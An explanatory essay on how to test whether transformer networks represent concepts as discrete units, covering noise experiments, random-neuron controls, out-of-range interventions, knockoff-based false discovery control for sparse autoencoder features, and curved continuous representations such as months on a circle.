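In chess, the best behavioural evidence for stored units was the limit on the number of chunks players could hold in memory. This limit has no obvious counterpart in a transformer, which can access every token in its input and so has no comparable store with three or seven places. The evidence for a transformer's units therefore has to come from interventions.

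### Three elements under noise

Suppose a network represents a name with three elements. An experimenter adds noise to the network's activity in 200 trials and checks which elements it can still reproduce. The network reproduces each element with probability 0.8.

If the elements are independent and each survives with probability 0.8, all three survive with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, none survives with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, and one or two survive with probability 0.48. If the elements form one unit, all three survive in 80% of trials and none survives in the other 20%. Average accuracy is 80% in both cases, so the experimenter has to look at which elements are lost together in each trial.

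| Expected number of trials out of 200 | All survive | Some survive | None survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent elements | 102 | 96 | 2 |
| One unit | 160 | 0 | 40 |
| One unit, with 1% reading errors | 155 | 6 | 39 |
| Separate elements, with uneven noise | 142 | 38 | 20 |

In the third row, the experimenter misreads each element 1% of the time, which produces a few apparent partial losses even if the unit is real.

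If the elements were independent, 200 trials would usually produce between 82 and 110 partial losses. A count near zero rules out independence, and 20 trials would have been enough to do so, but 200 give a more precise estimate of the rate. If none of the 200 trials produces a partial loss, the true rate is probably below 1.5% (the usual 95% confidence limit). However, elements that are not independent do not necessarily form a unit.

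The last row shows why. The noise is weak in three quarters of the trials, when each element survives 98% of the time, and strong in the rest, when each survives 26% of the time, so average survival is still 80%. The elements fail independently at either noise level, but strong noise often removes all three, while weak noise usually removes none. Combining the trials therefore makes the three elements look much more like a unit than they are.

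The experimenter can detect whether uneven noise is making separate elements fail together by analysing the strong-noise trials on their own. Those 50 trials should include about 29 partial losses if the elements are separate, and none if they form a unit. Groups of elements that straddle a proposed boundary are another control, since uneven noise should make them fail together too.

Shared input can have the same effect. If all three elements reach the end of the name through one attention head, noise in that head can remove all of them, even if later layers use them one at a time. Adding separate noise to each element after the head would distinguish the two cases, but this requires knowing where each element is, which may be what the experimenter is trying to find out.

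If the experimenter asks a language model to write out the name, a mistake in the first token can cause mistakes in the next two, because the model generates each token from the ones before it. Supplying the correct first token prevents this, but the model may then predict the other two from spelling patterns it has learned.

### A protocol

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model treats "polar bear" as one unit, and has extracted a direction for it from the model's activity at "bear". The researcher should choose the direction, the layer and all thresholds using one set of texts, then test them without changing them on a different kind of text, such as children's stories if the first set came from an encyclopaedia.

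Success on new data doesn't show that the researcher has found the only possible unit, or the right one. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined neurons that appear to predict when a model will answer wrongly. Across three sets of questions, they selected 22 of the 348,160 neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B, using classifiers that keep as few neurons as they can. On new questions, the classifiers predicted errors very well for biomedical questions but weakly for questions people had typed into a search engine.

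When Cavus and colleagues refitted the classifiers on resampled data, the set of selected neurons changed. On average, only 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared in at least one of two selections appeared in both. This is probably because 19 of the 22 neurons had close substitutes, with positive or negative correlations stronger than 0.7. A classifier of this kind picks more or less arbitrarily from a group of similar neurons.

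The researcher also needs a measure that was not used to define the unit. If the direction is the average activity on "polar bear", then using it to detect the phrase in new text mostly repeats the definition. A more informative test would be whether changing the activity along the direction changes the model's answers about where polar bears live or what they eat.

A test should include random units from the same layer, matched to the tested units in size and typical strength. Cavus and colleagues switched off nine selected neurons while Gemma answered trivia questions, and its accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. They conclude that random neurons from the same layers do not reproduce this effect. But switching off random neurons lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may have had nothing to do with which neurons were selected. Their significance test compared switching off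 the selected neurons with leaving them on, so it cannot show that the selected neurons matter more than random ones.

In a medical version of the model, random neurons did not reduce accuracy, but the selected ones reduced it by only 0.9 percentage points. For future work, Cavus and colleagues propose a stricter control that draws the random neurons from those that correlate strongly with the selected ones.

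For a unit that spans several tokens, the researcher should also test spans with shifted boundaries. With "polar bear" in "the polar bear is", shifting by one token gives "the polar" or "bear is". If these pairs pass the tests about as well as "polar bear", the tests are detecting a general property of neighbouring tokens.

Interventions should keep a network's activity within its normal range, which is hard because values that are normal individually can form an abnormal combination. Suppose normal activity fills a disc of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates exhaustively will eventually move activity outside the normal range for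 almost any shape of range, except a box aligned with the axes.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes a way to test whether researchers can detect the harmful cases. The study added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every test sentence but could switch on when an intervention produced unusual activity. Switching them off showed which interventions had succeeded only because of them.

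Two common measures of distance from normal activity at the patched site did not help distinguish interventions that worked through a hidden pathway from genuine ones. On a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", the hidden-pathway interventions tended to be closer to normal activity. Testing later neurons worked better. The researchers held each one within the range it showed in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared.

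This test ranked a false success above a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models. Guessing would give 50%. A version of the test that also covered combinations had some success, but the researchers consider the problem unsolved.

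It is unclear how often this matters in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for a search on subject-verb agreement that deliberately excluded the most likely directions. The check would have missed most unusual combinations in all of these models.

Before intervening, the researcher should write down what should change and what should stay the same. If "polar bear" is a unit, removing it should damage the model's answers about polar bears but not its answers about brown bears or polar explorers. Hu and colleagues recommend predicting where and when an effect will appear, and which later quantities will change. Shi and colleagues reserve the highest of their six levels of evidence for accounts that correctly predict the results of changes they were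 not fitted to.

The predictions should cover both removing the unit and adding it, because the two can give different results. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a small network with known features. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 features that closely matched a known direction never became active when the known feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, this happened with 2 of 22.

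Some of these inactive features could still steer the network. This happened when two known features pointed in opposite directions and the SAE had one direction for both. An SAE allows no negative strengths, so its feature became active for only one of the two. For the other, removing the SAE feature did nothing, but subtracting its direction from the network's activity still produced the right effect. A researcher who tested only steering would have wrongly concluded that the SAE feature could also be used to monitor the network.

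Backups can hide the effect of removing a unit, so some predictions should involve removing several units at once. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a brain area that mice use to prepare movements. When researchers briefly silenced the area on one side of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the movement was due. Silencing only one side would have made that side seem less important than it is.

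Finally, the researcher should repeat the tests on other tasks and on networks trained from different seeds. Another network may do the same job with different neurons, so the same ones need not reappear. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components that implemented it changed. In the study of false answers, the sets of neurons selected for trivia and biomedical questions shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but the sets for biomedical and search-engine questions shared none. This suggests that some of the selected neurons reflect the subject of the questions rather than a general tendency to answer wrongly.

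### Controlling false discoveries

Some features in a large dictionary will match any given concept by chance. If a researcher tests 10,000 useless features at the 5% level, about 500 will pass. The false discovery rate is the share of passing features that are useless, averaged over many repetitions of the experiment.

The knockoff method controls this rate by giving every feature an artificial counterpart, called a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the real features, but the researcher generates them without using the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from all the features and knockoffs. Each feature's score, W, is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.

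A useless feature is as likely to lose to its rival as to beat it. The number of large negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive scores are due to luck. For a target rate of 10%, the method uses the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 excerpts from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Out of 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activity, and the method selected 129 of these. At most 11 features can have scored at or below −t, because (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would raise the ratio above 0.1.

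The guarantee depends on how closely the rivals resemble the real features. Enkhbayar drew the rivals from a normal distribution, but SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the actual false discovery rate could differ from 10%. The rivals are also generated randomly, and Enkhbayar reports only one random seed, so a different seed might change which features are selected.

A feature can fail Enkhbayar's test and still carry information about sentiment, so the conclusion that about 75% of the features carry none does not follow. The method limits false positives but not the number of informative features it misses. It also tests whether a feature adds information beyond the other features, so two near-duplicates can both fail even if each is informative on its own. The 19 neurons with close substitutes in the study by Cavus and colleagues might fail such a test for this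 reason.

As Enkhbayar acknowledges, passing shows that a feature is associated with the labels, not that it has a causal effect, so the method is best used to choose which features to intervene on. Those interventions need their own correction for multiple comparisons, because testing 129 features at the 5% level could still produce about six false positives.

### Overlapping and nested units

A network's units may share elements, as Go players' groups do. Suppose one unit contains A, B and C, and another contains C, D and E. Each unit survives noise with probability 0.8, independently of the other, and C survives if either unit does.

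| What survives | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| All five elements | 64% |
| C, D and E | 16% |
| A, B and C | 16% |
| Nothing | 4% |

An experimenter who treated the five elements as one proposed unit would find partial losses in 32% of trials and might reject it. But only four of the 32 possible patterns of loss ever occur, and both units can be identified from them. The experimenter should therefore record which elements are lost in each trial, and measure the dependence between every pair of elements before grouping them.

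Nested units can be tested in a similar way. "New York" can be a unit and also part of the larger unit "New York Times". If noise destroys only the larger unit, the model might still represent the city but not the newspaper. If "New York" is a unit, noise should rarely destroy "New" and leave "York".

SAEs have particular difficulty with nested concepts because a specific feature can activate in place of a general one, a problem known as feature absorption. If an animal feature stayed inactive on "polar bear" for this reason, removing it would not change how the network processes "polar bear", even if the network used a general representation of animals. Testing the general and specific features both separately and together would help avoid wrongly concluding that the network doesn't use the general representation.

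### Curved structure without discrete units

Some activity may have no discrete units. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a model trained to predict the next image of a car moving in a valley. The model's activity for different car positions lay along a curve, in the same order as the positions. When the researchers moved the activity along this curve, the predicted car moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved it in a straight line between two positions, the images became garbled or the car jumped to another place.

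This is good evidence that the model represents position continuously, although the comparison with straight lines is biased towards the curve. The researchers fitted the curve to activity from real images, so moving along it produces states close to ones the model already handles. A straight line between two points on the curve passes through states outside the normal range, and that alone could garble the images.

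Dividing such a curve into units can hide what it represents. Goodfire found a region of a language model's activity that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "door". An SAE represented it with 23 features, including ones for words beginning with "Hor", words beginning with "Port" and the word "correlation". None of the features' descriptions mentioned rhyme.

Continuous structure can also produce a false boundary effect. Language models arrange the months in a circle. Suppose a researcher divides the circle into four groups of three, starting with January, February and March. Two months in the same group are 1.33 steps apart on average, compared with 3.70 for two months in different groups. If nearby months have similar activity, the groups will seem to have clear boundaries even though the researcher chose them arbitrarily.

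The researcher can detect the mistake by shifting the boundaries, because starting the groups in February gives exactly the same averages. The researcher could also compare only neighbouring months, since March and April are in different groups but are as close together as February and March. If the groups were real discrete units, the original boundaries should do better than the shifted ones, and neighbours on opposite sides of a boundary should be less alike than neighbours on the same side.

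Noise and small interventions provide further evidence about whether a model represents months as positions on a continuous circle or as discrete units. If it uses a circle, a little noise should turn January into December or February, whereas losing a discrete unit could leave the model with no month or an unrelated one. Moving the activity gradually from March to April should have a gradual effect if later layers use the position on the circle, and a sudden one if they treat the months as separate categories.

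Later computations might use the same circle in different ways. A step that estimates the temperature could respond to every small movement around the circle, while a step that names the season changes its answer at only four points. The activity would then be continuous for the first step and divided into four units for the second.
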